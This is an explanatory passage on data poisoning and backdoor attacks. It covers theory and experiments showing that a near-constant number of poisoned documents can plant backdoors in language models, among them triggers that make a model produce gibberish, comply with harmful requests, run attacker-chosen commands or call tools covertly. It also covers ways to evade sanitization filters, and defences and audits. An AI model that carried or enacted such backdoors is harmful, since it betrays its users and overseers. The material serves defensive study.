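Real data rarely divide so neatly into directions that clean examples use and directions they never use. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies triggers that shift an input by a fixed amount, in data with any distribution. It finds that the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data determine the result. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds.

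For Gaussian data that vary in every direction, the trigger's length must be at least on the order of √(ln N), where N is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises this minimum by a factor of only about 1.4. Part of this increase arises because a backdoor counts as successful only if the error on triggered inputs shrinks as fast as the clean model's error.

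A backdoor can work even when its trigger is faint. In an experiment on MNIST, Wang, Kundu and colleagues added a square patch to the lower right corner of the images, which is normally blank. At a patch brightness of 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, the backdoor worked on 91% of triggered images, although accuracy on clean images was only 89%. At a brightness of 30, both figures were 99%.

These results assume that the poisoned share stays fixed as the dataset grows. Wang, Kundu and colleagues leave open what happens when it shrinks towards zero, but their upper limit on the error for triggered inputs gives a hint. If the clean data don't vary in the trigger's direction, the limit reduces to r/ρ, where ρ is the poisoned share and r is the model's average error on data like the training set. With m poisoned examples in a dataset of N, ρ is m/N. If r falls in proportion to 1/N, the limit is proportional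 to 1/m, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. If r falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, m must grow in proportion to √N to give the attacker the same guarantee.

They expect the answer to depend on the learning algorithm, and give the example of a learner that takes a vote among the k training examples nearest to an input. Suppose a strong trigger moves inputs far from all the clean data. With k = 5, three poisoned examples win the vote, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a million. If the learner instead sets k to the square root of the number of training examples, a million examples give k = 1,000, and the attacker needs 501 poisoned examples.

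Granziol and Flynn's *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* gives a case in which neither the count nor the fraction alone decides. They fit a linear regression to random inputs that vary equally in all p features. The labels, +1 and −1, are unrelated to the inputs. A share θ of the training examples carries a trigger of strength α and the false label +1. With almost no penalty on the weights, the average score of a new triggered input is

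α²θ/(1 + α²θ).

The published formula gives a value twice as large, but this must be a mistake, because a very strong trigger would then produce a score of 2 when the poisoned label is 1. The published variance matches the one above and is roughly p/N when θ is small.

With 100 features and a trigger of five standard deviations, the corrected formulas give:

| Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share | Triggered inputs classified as +1 |
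|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

Without poison, the last figure would be 50%. With a hundred times as much clean data, the same 100 poisoned examples are much less effective, because every clean input here contains a small random amount of the trigger and so helps keep the trigger's weight near zero. But the attacker can make up for this with only ten times as many poisoned examples, since the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the dataset's size.

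### The near-constant count in language models

Large language models learn from text that developers collect from the web, and larger models usually train on more of it. If an attack's success depended on the fraction of training data that was poisoned, attackers would need more poisoned documents as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

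Half of the set-ups used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all at the two smaller model sizes, used half or double that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, and each of the 24 combinations was run three times. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

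They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably gibberish. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
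| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The required number is between 100 and 250 for all of these models, so it differs by a factor of at most 2.5, while the largest training set is 43 times the smallest. If the number grew with the square root of the data, as in the linear regression above, it would have increased more than sixfold. But the larger models were trained on more data, and larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have hidden a protective effect of the clean data. For a single model size, the amount of data varied only fourfold, so square-root growth would only double the number, and a doubling fits within the range of 100 to 250.

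Memorisation capacity explains why extra clean data may not protect a model, but it does not explain why backdooring a larger model takes no more poisoned examples. In Manoj and Blum's formula, the number of poisoned examples grows with the VC dimension, which usually grows with the number of parameters. That number is always enough for an attack, but an attack may need far fewer in practice.

Two further experiments did not vary the model. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When many of these examples were in the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. The researchers suspect that success depends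 on the number of weight updates that include poisoned examples.

The other experiment concerned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result.

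This hundredfold range is the strongest evidence that, for a given model, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction of the training data. However, the added data were ordinary instructions, which have little to do with harmful requests. The training sets also contained harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, but always in the same number as the poisoned examples. The experiment therefore does not show what adding many more refusals would do.

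Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the models with the German backdoor on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but not in a simple way. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

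The backdoor probably fades because nothing maintains the planted rule once the poison stops, while clean training keeps changing the weights the rule relies on. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) builds a defence on this effect. It defines a backdoor's absorption lifespan as the largest number of consecutive clean training steps before its success rate drops below a chosen threshold.

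### Does a constant count contradict the N/n limit?

According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang, Levine and Feizi, a learner can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned samples, a limit that grows with the training set. An attack that needs 250 documents at every size is consistent with this, because the limit is a ceiling for the best possible defence and ordinary training can tolerate far fewer poisoned samples.

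More clean data does protect a voting scheme like the earlier ones. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models on separate parts of a set of 10 million documents. An attacker's 250 poisoned documents can affect at most 250 of the models, or 25%. If the set grows to 200 million documents and the parts stay the same size, there are 20,000 models, and the same 250 documents can affect at most 1.25% of them.

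Ordinary training puts all the documents into one model, so 250 poisoned documents can keep their full effect on a trigger that appears in no other document. The voting scheme would be a poor substitute for ordinary training, because a language model trained on 10,000 documents could barely write. The experiments by Souly and colleagues used training without a defense, so they do not test the conjecture.

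### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, had written every list for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and after fine-tuning on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

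Longer training does not explain the change, because the model still gave no German answers when it trained on the 5,000 lists alone for just as many steps. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean examples with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%.

Clarke and colleagues propose that when a model trains only on the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together. The model can link the German to either, and a small change to how it handles number lists is the easier way to fit the data. Clean lists without the name rule out that option, so the model has to link the German to Michael.

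They found the same pattern in a small network for handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 images of digits from 0 to 4 with a patch in the corner and the label 7. Without clean images of these digits, the network classified only 9.8% of patched fives, sixes, eights and nines as 7. With 9,000 clean images of zeros to fours, the figure rose to 60.5%. The same number of additional fives, sixes, eights and nines lowered it to 6.2%. The patch nearly always worked on the digits from 0 to 4, so the clean images of these digits spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

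A regression with one feature for the task and one for the trigger reproduces the main pattern. With P poisoned and K clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

L = 1/(1 + c/P + c/(a + qK)).

Here q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The parameters a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the weights of the task and the trigger, respectively. The table uses q = 1 and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

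| Poisoned examples, P | Clean examples, K | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 500 | 10,000,000 | 25% |
| 50 | 10,000,000 | 3% |

Once there are many clean examples, the last term in the formula vanishes and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This could explain the near-constant count, although the formula describes a single small regression, not language model pretraining.

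The formula also does not account for part of the experimental results. When the poisoned fraction was so low that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. But one poisoned example per batch cannot be a general minimum. Training on 260 billion tokens takes far more than 250 batches, so most batches in the largest runs by Souly and colleagues contained no poison, and the backdoor still took hold.

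*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar threshold for backdoors that make an AI agent call software tools without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. With too little clean data, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples than that this number stays the same as the dataset grows.

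### Does the count depend on the behaviour?

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of a very simple behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that makes a model safe and useful, and they left more complex behaviours to future work.

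Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning only this stage, and then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's chosen command. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

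With 0.1% poison, the backdoor survived all the later training. When the trigger was one that can occur in ordinary requests, the success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three sizes received the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the larger models learned more from the poison or kept more of what they learned.

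This behaviour needed far more than 250 documents. In these experiments, a 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20.0% at the full dose in a run with the same kind of poison. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run, and 50,000 documents gave a lower rate, 0.8%, so random variation matters at this level.

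Hu and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training. They did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results do not establish whether that number would also stay constant for this harder behaviour as datasets grow. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so they do not extend the tested range beyond 13 billion.

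Some evidence suggests that the fraction of data poisoned can also matter. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Rando and Tramèr on the stage in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers, where poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore not stay constant at every stage, as it does in pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning.

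### Poison that works without a trigger

If a backdoor escapes dilution because clean data lack the trigger, poison without a trigger should depend more on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted training text affects a language model's general quality. They compared matched models with and without poison and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows

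Cε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text. The constants C and a change with the model's size and over the course of training.

They proved that in a smooth learning problem the exponent a would normally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples that carry much of the useful information. They solved a simplified regression with such data. In one version, the exponent is 0.6 when the number of features grows as fast as the number of examples, and 1.33 when examples are far more plentiful than features. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth reduces the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 22-fold in the second. More clean data therefore reduce general damage of this kind both by lowering the poisoned share and by making a low share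 less harmful.

Poison can also shift a model's preferences without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested how often language models preferred one named entity over another after training on slanted public discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised that rate by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning on clean data left about 40% of the effect in this model, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

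Size had the opposite effect on the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. After all the clean training, the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the missing trigger may partly explain the opposite results. Ordinary instruction data can change a model's responses on everyday subjects, but it contains almost no examples of a string that only the attacker uses.

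## What can a defender change?

Defenders can change most of the properties that determine the damage. They can shrink the constraint set with filters, separate the classes with better features, and limit the influence of each training example with voting. Adding clean data dilutes poison meant to raise the overall error, but it does little against many backdoors.

### Shrinking the attacker's room

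Many filters discard points that lie unusually far from the other points with the same label. Steinhardt and colleagues studied two of them. The sphere filter keeps a point x only if its straight-line distance from the average μ of its own class is small enough:

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r.

The slab filter looks only at the position along the line that joins the two class averages. If μ′ is the average of the other class, it keeps points with

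|(x − μ)·(μ − μ′)| ≤ s.

This works well on the earlier filter that counts "prize" and "meeting". The three genuine spam emails lie within 1.4 of their class average. An attacker's email that is labelled spam but contains "meeting" four times and "prize" zero times lies 4.3 away, so a sphere of radius 1.5 removes it. Among emails labelled spam, a slab just wide enough for the genuine ones keeps only those with scores from 1 to 3. Every email that passes is then on the correct side for its label, and the clean model has no loss on it. Poison can therefore no longer give a model that misclassifies the genuine emails a lower training loss than the clean model.

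Irrelevant words weaken both the sphere and slab filters. Suppose the model also counts 100 words that occur twice on average in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 and weights of 0.1 or −0.1. A typical genuine email then lies about 10 from its class average, so the sphere's radius must be at least that large. An attacker can stay within that radius and change each of these counts by one in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by 10. Random variation in these words shifts a genuine email's score by only about 1, because it mostly cancels out. The slab filter doesn't catch the attacker's change either, because these words don't affect the position along the line between the class averages.

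Suya and colleagues combined the two filters and measured how they changed the damage and Sep/Size, the distance between the classes relative to the attacker's room. Each cell in the table gives the value without the filters, then with them. Errors are in per cent and error increases in percentage points.

| Dataset and poisoning ratio | Base error | Error increase | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 1.2 → 2.4 | 7.7 → 1.0 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
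| Dogfish, 3% | 0.8 → 1.2 | 8.7 → 4.3 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
| Enron, 3% | 2.9 → 3.2 | 31.9 → 25.6 | 0.01 → 0.11 |

Filtering barely changed Sep/SD, the distance between the classes relative to their spread, on any of the three datasets, so the filters seem to work mainly by limiting which poisoned points an attacker can add. On Enron, they prevented only a fifth of the damage, because a filter that keeps most genuine emails cannot remove the overlap between the two classes' scores.

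The Dogfish figures may be final errors rather than error increases. In their main results, Suya and colleagues report an increase of 7.9 points without filters, and adding the base error of 0.8% gives exactly 8.7%. If both Dogfish figures are final errors, the filters reduced the increase from 7.9 to 3.1 points.

Filters also discard some genuine data. On MNIST 1–7, they doubled the error of a model trained on clean data, from 1.2% to 2.4%. The strongest known attack with 3% poison raises the unfiltered model's error to 3.6%, so filtering can lower the error by at most 1.2 points at that poison level, and it raises the error by the same amount if nobody attacks. At 10% poison, the filters are clearly worthwhile because they reduce the error from 8.9% to 3.4%.

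A defender can also shrink the constraint set by simplifying the inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues mention a rule that accepts only documents made up of approved words. Deleting the 100 irrelevant words from the example would have a similar effect, raising Sep/Size from 0.08 back to 0.5. Poisoned data cannot influence the word list if the defender chooses it without using the training data.

### When the attacker knows the filter

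A filter that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who plans for it. Koh and colleagues tested their attacks against five filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The others removed points with a high training loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points flagged using singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD filter is based on the assumption that clean data vary mainly in a few directions, so it removes points that have large components in other directions.

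"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" counts an attack as successful only if it substantially raises the error against every filter, tested one at a time. Its attacks did so on the Enron spam dataset with 3% poisoned data. The attacker can limit the search for harmful points to those a filter would keep, and can place many copies of a point at the same location. The copies defeat the nearest-neighbour filter because each has another copy right beside it.

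Poison can also move the filter. The near-perfect results that Steinhardt and colleagues obtained on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish relied on a filter that used the true class averages. A real defender has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. Suppose each of two classes has 100 clean points, and the attacker adds 60 points at one location to one class, a poisoning ratio of 30%. These points pull the class average towards them, so they can lie 1.6 times as far from the true average as the sphere's radius and still pass the filter. With six points, or 3%, they can lie only 1.06 times as far.

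The slab filter is easier to subvert because moving one class average also rotates the line between the two averages. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues used this to raise the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST 1–7 and to 22% on Dogfish. With up to 5% poison, MNIST 1–7 remained safe. Its average training loss was at most 0.12, which would limit the error to about 12%.

One remedy is to calculate the averages from data that the attacker could not have touched. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analysed filters of this kind for models that learn from a stream of examples. Depending on where the slab lies, the attacker either cannot reach the target model with any number of points or can get as close to it as desired. In the second case, getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of additional points. A clean starting set prevents the attacker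 from corrupting the filter, but the attack may still succeed using points that the filter accepts.

Detecting backdoors also requires clean reference data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trigger attack that works must leave a statistically detectable difference between the poisoned data and the clean data. The proof assumes that the data source was once clean. Without that assumption, a defender could face the earlier problem of the newsletters and receipts, where the poisoned data for one task look exactly like the data for another.

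The test that Esfandiari and colleagues built on this result runs in polynomial time. It is guaranteed only to do better than guessing, but that guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. On a set of German traffic signs, its false negative rate was 1.2% higher than that of the best existing method, and its false positive rate was 0.4% lower. On CIFAR images, both rates were slightly lower.

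### Better features

A better feature extractor can move the classes farther apart, while a filter barely changes the distance between them. Suya and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and ships, using feature extractors from LeNet, a small network, and from ResNet-18 at several stages of its training. For each extractor, they kept the features fixed, trained a linear classifier on them and attacked it.

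The attacker could set each feature to any value between its minimum and maximum in the clean data. A defender with a small clean sample could enforce the same limits with a simple filter. As the extractor improved, Sep/SD and Sep/Size both rose, and poisoning increased the error by less. That increase had a correlation of −0.98 with each measure.

Those extractors had already been trained on labelled trucks and ships, which made the test too easy. Suya and colleagues therefore repeated it after removing both classes from the extractors' training data.

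| Correlation with the error increase | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|
| Extractors trained on all ten classes | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| The same, ResNet-18 only | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Extractors that never saw trucks or ships | −0.66 | −0.90 |
| The same, ResNet-18 only | −0.90 | −0.99 |

Better extractors still reduced the damage, but the two measures no longer always rose together. Sep/SD had a correlation of −0.66 with the damage, so it accounts for about 44% of the variation, compared with 81% for Sep/Size. Among the ResNet-18 extractors, the number of training epochs predicted the damage as well as either measure, with a correlation of −0.99. Anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with the damage similarly, and the experiment included only a handful of extractors. It shows that better features can help, but not which property is responsible.

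Here, poison can affect only the final linear classifier, which is the situation the theory describes. In the earlier tests on neural networks, it could also change the features.

A fixed extractor does not make the final training stage safe. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) considers attackers who poison only the new task's data while the extractor is fixed and trustworthy, and treats this as a serious threat to people who rely on pretrained models.

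The extractor may also be untrustworthy, because developers often train such models on huge amounts of unlabelled web data. The US National Security Agency and five partner agencies warn in *AI Data Security* (2025) that compromised data can affect both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one. They advise organisations to ask model providers for assurances about their training data. High Sep/SD and Sep/Size values can't replace these assurances, because clean images can still look perfectly separated if the extractor contains a backdoor that moves an image into the wrong class only when a trigger is present.

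### Voting among models that share no data

Features that make a task learnable from fewer examples also strengthen voting defences. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced, works in three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the content of that example.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part, with a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
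3. Each model votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

Each example's hash depends only on that example, so adding or removing one doesn't move any other example to a different part. The change therefore affects only one model. Replacing an example is one removal and one addition, so it can affect two models.

Suppose nine models vote on an image, with six votes for "cat", two for "dog" and one for "ship". An attacker who adds one poisoned example can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, leaving five against three. A second example could make it four against four, and "cat" would still win if it comes first in the order used to break ties. In that case, the prediction has a certificate for two examples, which is a proof that adding or removing up to two can't change it. A third could change the result.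 In general, the certificate covers half the vote gap between the top two labels, rounded down, after subtracting one from the gap if a tie would go to the other label.

Splitting the training data into more parts means an attacker must change more votes, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. Following their conjecture, Wang, Levine and Feizi therefore used DPA with more data-efficient image classifiers, which they trained with automatic image distortions.

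Because these classifiers need only half as much data on CIFAR-10, the defender can use twice as many parts, for instance 500 parts of 100 images instead of 250 parts of 200. If the shares of votes stay the same, the gap in votes doubles, and so does the certified amount of poison. Wang and colleagues found roughly this result. On the German traffic signs, where the reduction in data was larger, the certified amount more than tripled.

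The distortions may not explain all of the improvement, since the new models were also trained with smaller batches, a lower learning rate and three to five times as many passes through the data. The cause matters little for the defence, however, as long as each model needs fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues also used this reasoning to explain why one defence seemed to outperform DPA. It classifies an image by the labels of similar training images, and measures similarity with a fixed description of the edges in each image. It tolerated much more poison than DPA when low clean accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues gave the models in DPA the same description of edges, DPA became about equally robust, so the advantage had come from using features that were not learned from the poisoned data.

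If the attacker can change labels but not inputs, the defender can learn features from the whole dataset without using the labels. Each model in an ensemble then needs only the labels in its own part of the data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies certificates for such ensembles that give the exact amount of label poisoning a prediction can withstand, rather than a lower bound.

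Other recent work adapts voting to new settings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of linked items, where the examples are not independent. The guarantee holds as long as the part that a link or label belongs to does not depend on anything else the attacker can change. In *CARVY-FL* (2026), the voters are models trained by separate groups of participants in federated learning, where people train a shared model without pooling their data. Counting votes does not depend on recognising attackers, who, according to the paper, can evade many filters by making their contributions look ordinary.

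### Why the certificates are so loose

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given amount of poison. DPA with 500 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 at 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set. Suya and colleagues point out that the best known indiscriminate attack lowers an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 95% to 81%, even with 3% poison. On MNIST, a refined version of DPA with 1,200 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% at 1% poison, while the best known attack with 3% poison lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%.

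The two zeros follow almost entirely from how the votes are counted. Even if all 500 models agree, changing 250 votes produces a tie, so no certificate can cover more than 250 images. With 1,200 parts, the limit is 600 images, which is exactly 1% of MNIST. Any other dataset of the same size would give almost the same result, so the zeros are not evidence that CIFAR-10 or MNIST is fragile.

Below the ceiling, certificates are still pessimistic, partly because they are computed separately for each test input. Suppose five models vote on three images with two possible labels. Models 1, 2 and 3 classify image A correctly, models 3, 4 and 5 classify image B correctly, and models 1, 2 and 4 classify image C correctly. Each image has a three-to-two majority, so one corrupted model could overturn any one of them, and the certified accuracy against one poisoned example is 0%. But no model is in the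 majority for all three images, so the attacker can overturn at most two of them at once.

The certificates also assume that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control over a model's vote. With 100 images in each part, one poisoned image is 1% of the model's training data. Biggio and colleagues poisoned the same proportion with a single mislabelled digit, and their model still classified most test images correctly. Suya and colleagues suggest that the properties behind the differences between datasets also determine how much harm one poisoned example does within a part. Certificates that accounted for this could be much higher, but nobody has yet derived them from Sep/SD and Sep/Size.

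### Protecting the most exposed examples

A defender who cannot protect every prediction equally well can start with those that are easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues recommend ranking test examples by how consistently models from different clean training runs classify them correctly. The defender can then inspect the lowest-ranked examples by hand, check whether several models disagree about them, or apply certified defences to them.

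This score requires the true labels, which a defender often lacks. Xu and colleagues therefore propose the dominant prediction score, the share of an image's predictions during clean training that go to its most frequently predicted label. Among the 20% of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, that label was the true one 99.55% of the time.

However, the dominant prediction score cannot distinguish an image the models always label correctly from one they always give the same wrong label. It also predicts attack success less well than the score that uses true labels. On the 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with attack success was −0.095 for gradient matching and −0.390 for bullseye polytope.

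The ranking may be better at finding the safest examples than at finding a small number of vulnerable ones. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack VGG-13, another image network, and tried to induce each of two wrong labels. The success rates for the two labels were 9% and 22% on the images with the highest scores, 97% and 78% on images in the middle, and 100% for both on the images with the lowest scores. A defender who protected only the lowest-scoring few per cent would leave many easy targets exposed.

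The ranking can also take a lot of compute, since it requires many clean training runs. Someone who has only a finished model can instead calculate the poisoning distance, which is the smallest step in the model's weights that produces a chosen wrong label. Both methods require the defender to know in advance which inputs matter. That is realistic for a company that wants to protect emails from a particular client, but less so for a public service that receives new inputs all the time.

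### Limiting how much poison gets in

All these defences work better when the attacker controls less of the data. According to the NSA, buying expired web domains can give an attacker enough control over some public image collections to poison them for roughly $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. These collections are lists of links, so whoever owns a domain can replace the images behind its links. If the curator publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of every file, people who download the files later can discard any that have changed.

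Hashes do not help if the poison was there when the curator made the list. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its text at known times, and an attacker can edit pages just before Wikipedia copies them. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agency suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

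Data from a general web crawl have no curator and no original version to compare them with. The NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. It advises organisations without the resources to check such data not to use them. It describes filtering by developers of large models as "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing precise methods is not yet practical.

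The NSA also recommends adding more training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. This is sensible when the poison's effect depends on its share of the data, but it may do little against backdoors.

### An audit before training

A practitioner can combine these methods into an audit:

1. List who can contribute training data, how many examples they could add, and which inputs and labels they could choose. This gives an estimate of the poisoning ratio ε and the constraint set C.
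2. Set aside a sample that outsiders could not have altered, such as data that staff collected and labelled themselves. Train a clean model on one part of it and measure the base error on the rest.
3. Calculate Sep/SD and Sep/Size on the held-out part, once for all points and once for the correctly classified ones. A Sep/Size below ε is a warning sign. For a rough comparison, Sep/Size is about 0.01 for Enron and 0.23 for the digits one and seven.
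4. Attack a copy of the system with several strong methods, at the expected ε and at several times that amount, because the damage can jump. Repeat the attacks with the planned filter in place, assuming that the attacker knows it and can influence its averages.
5. For a linear model, calculate an upper limit on the error under any attack, using the method of Steinhardt and colleagues.
6. Attack the groups and single predictions that matter most, and plant some test backdoors.

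Steinhardt and colleagues intend their limits to help defenders choose a defence at the design stage, not to guarantee how a deployed system will perform. When clean data are unavailable, they suggest testing the defence on similar public datasets. This can reveal a bad defence, but datasets differ so much that a good result may not carry over to the defender's own data.

Even after a thorough audit, the calculated limit on damage may be far above the damage from the strongest attack tried, as it is for MNIST 1–7. Sep/SD and Sep/Size cannot narrow this gap, because they rank datasets by vulnerability but do not predict an error rate. They also depend on the learning algorithm, so the defender has to repeat the audit after changing the model, its features or the filter.

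If the supposedly clean sample already contains poison, every later step uses the wrong baseline. The backdoor test covers only the triggers and behaviours the defender thought to try.
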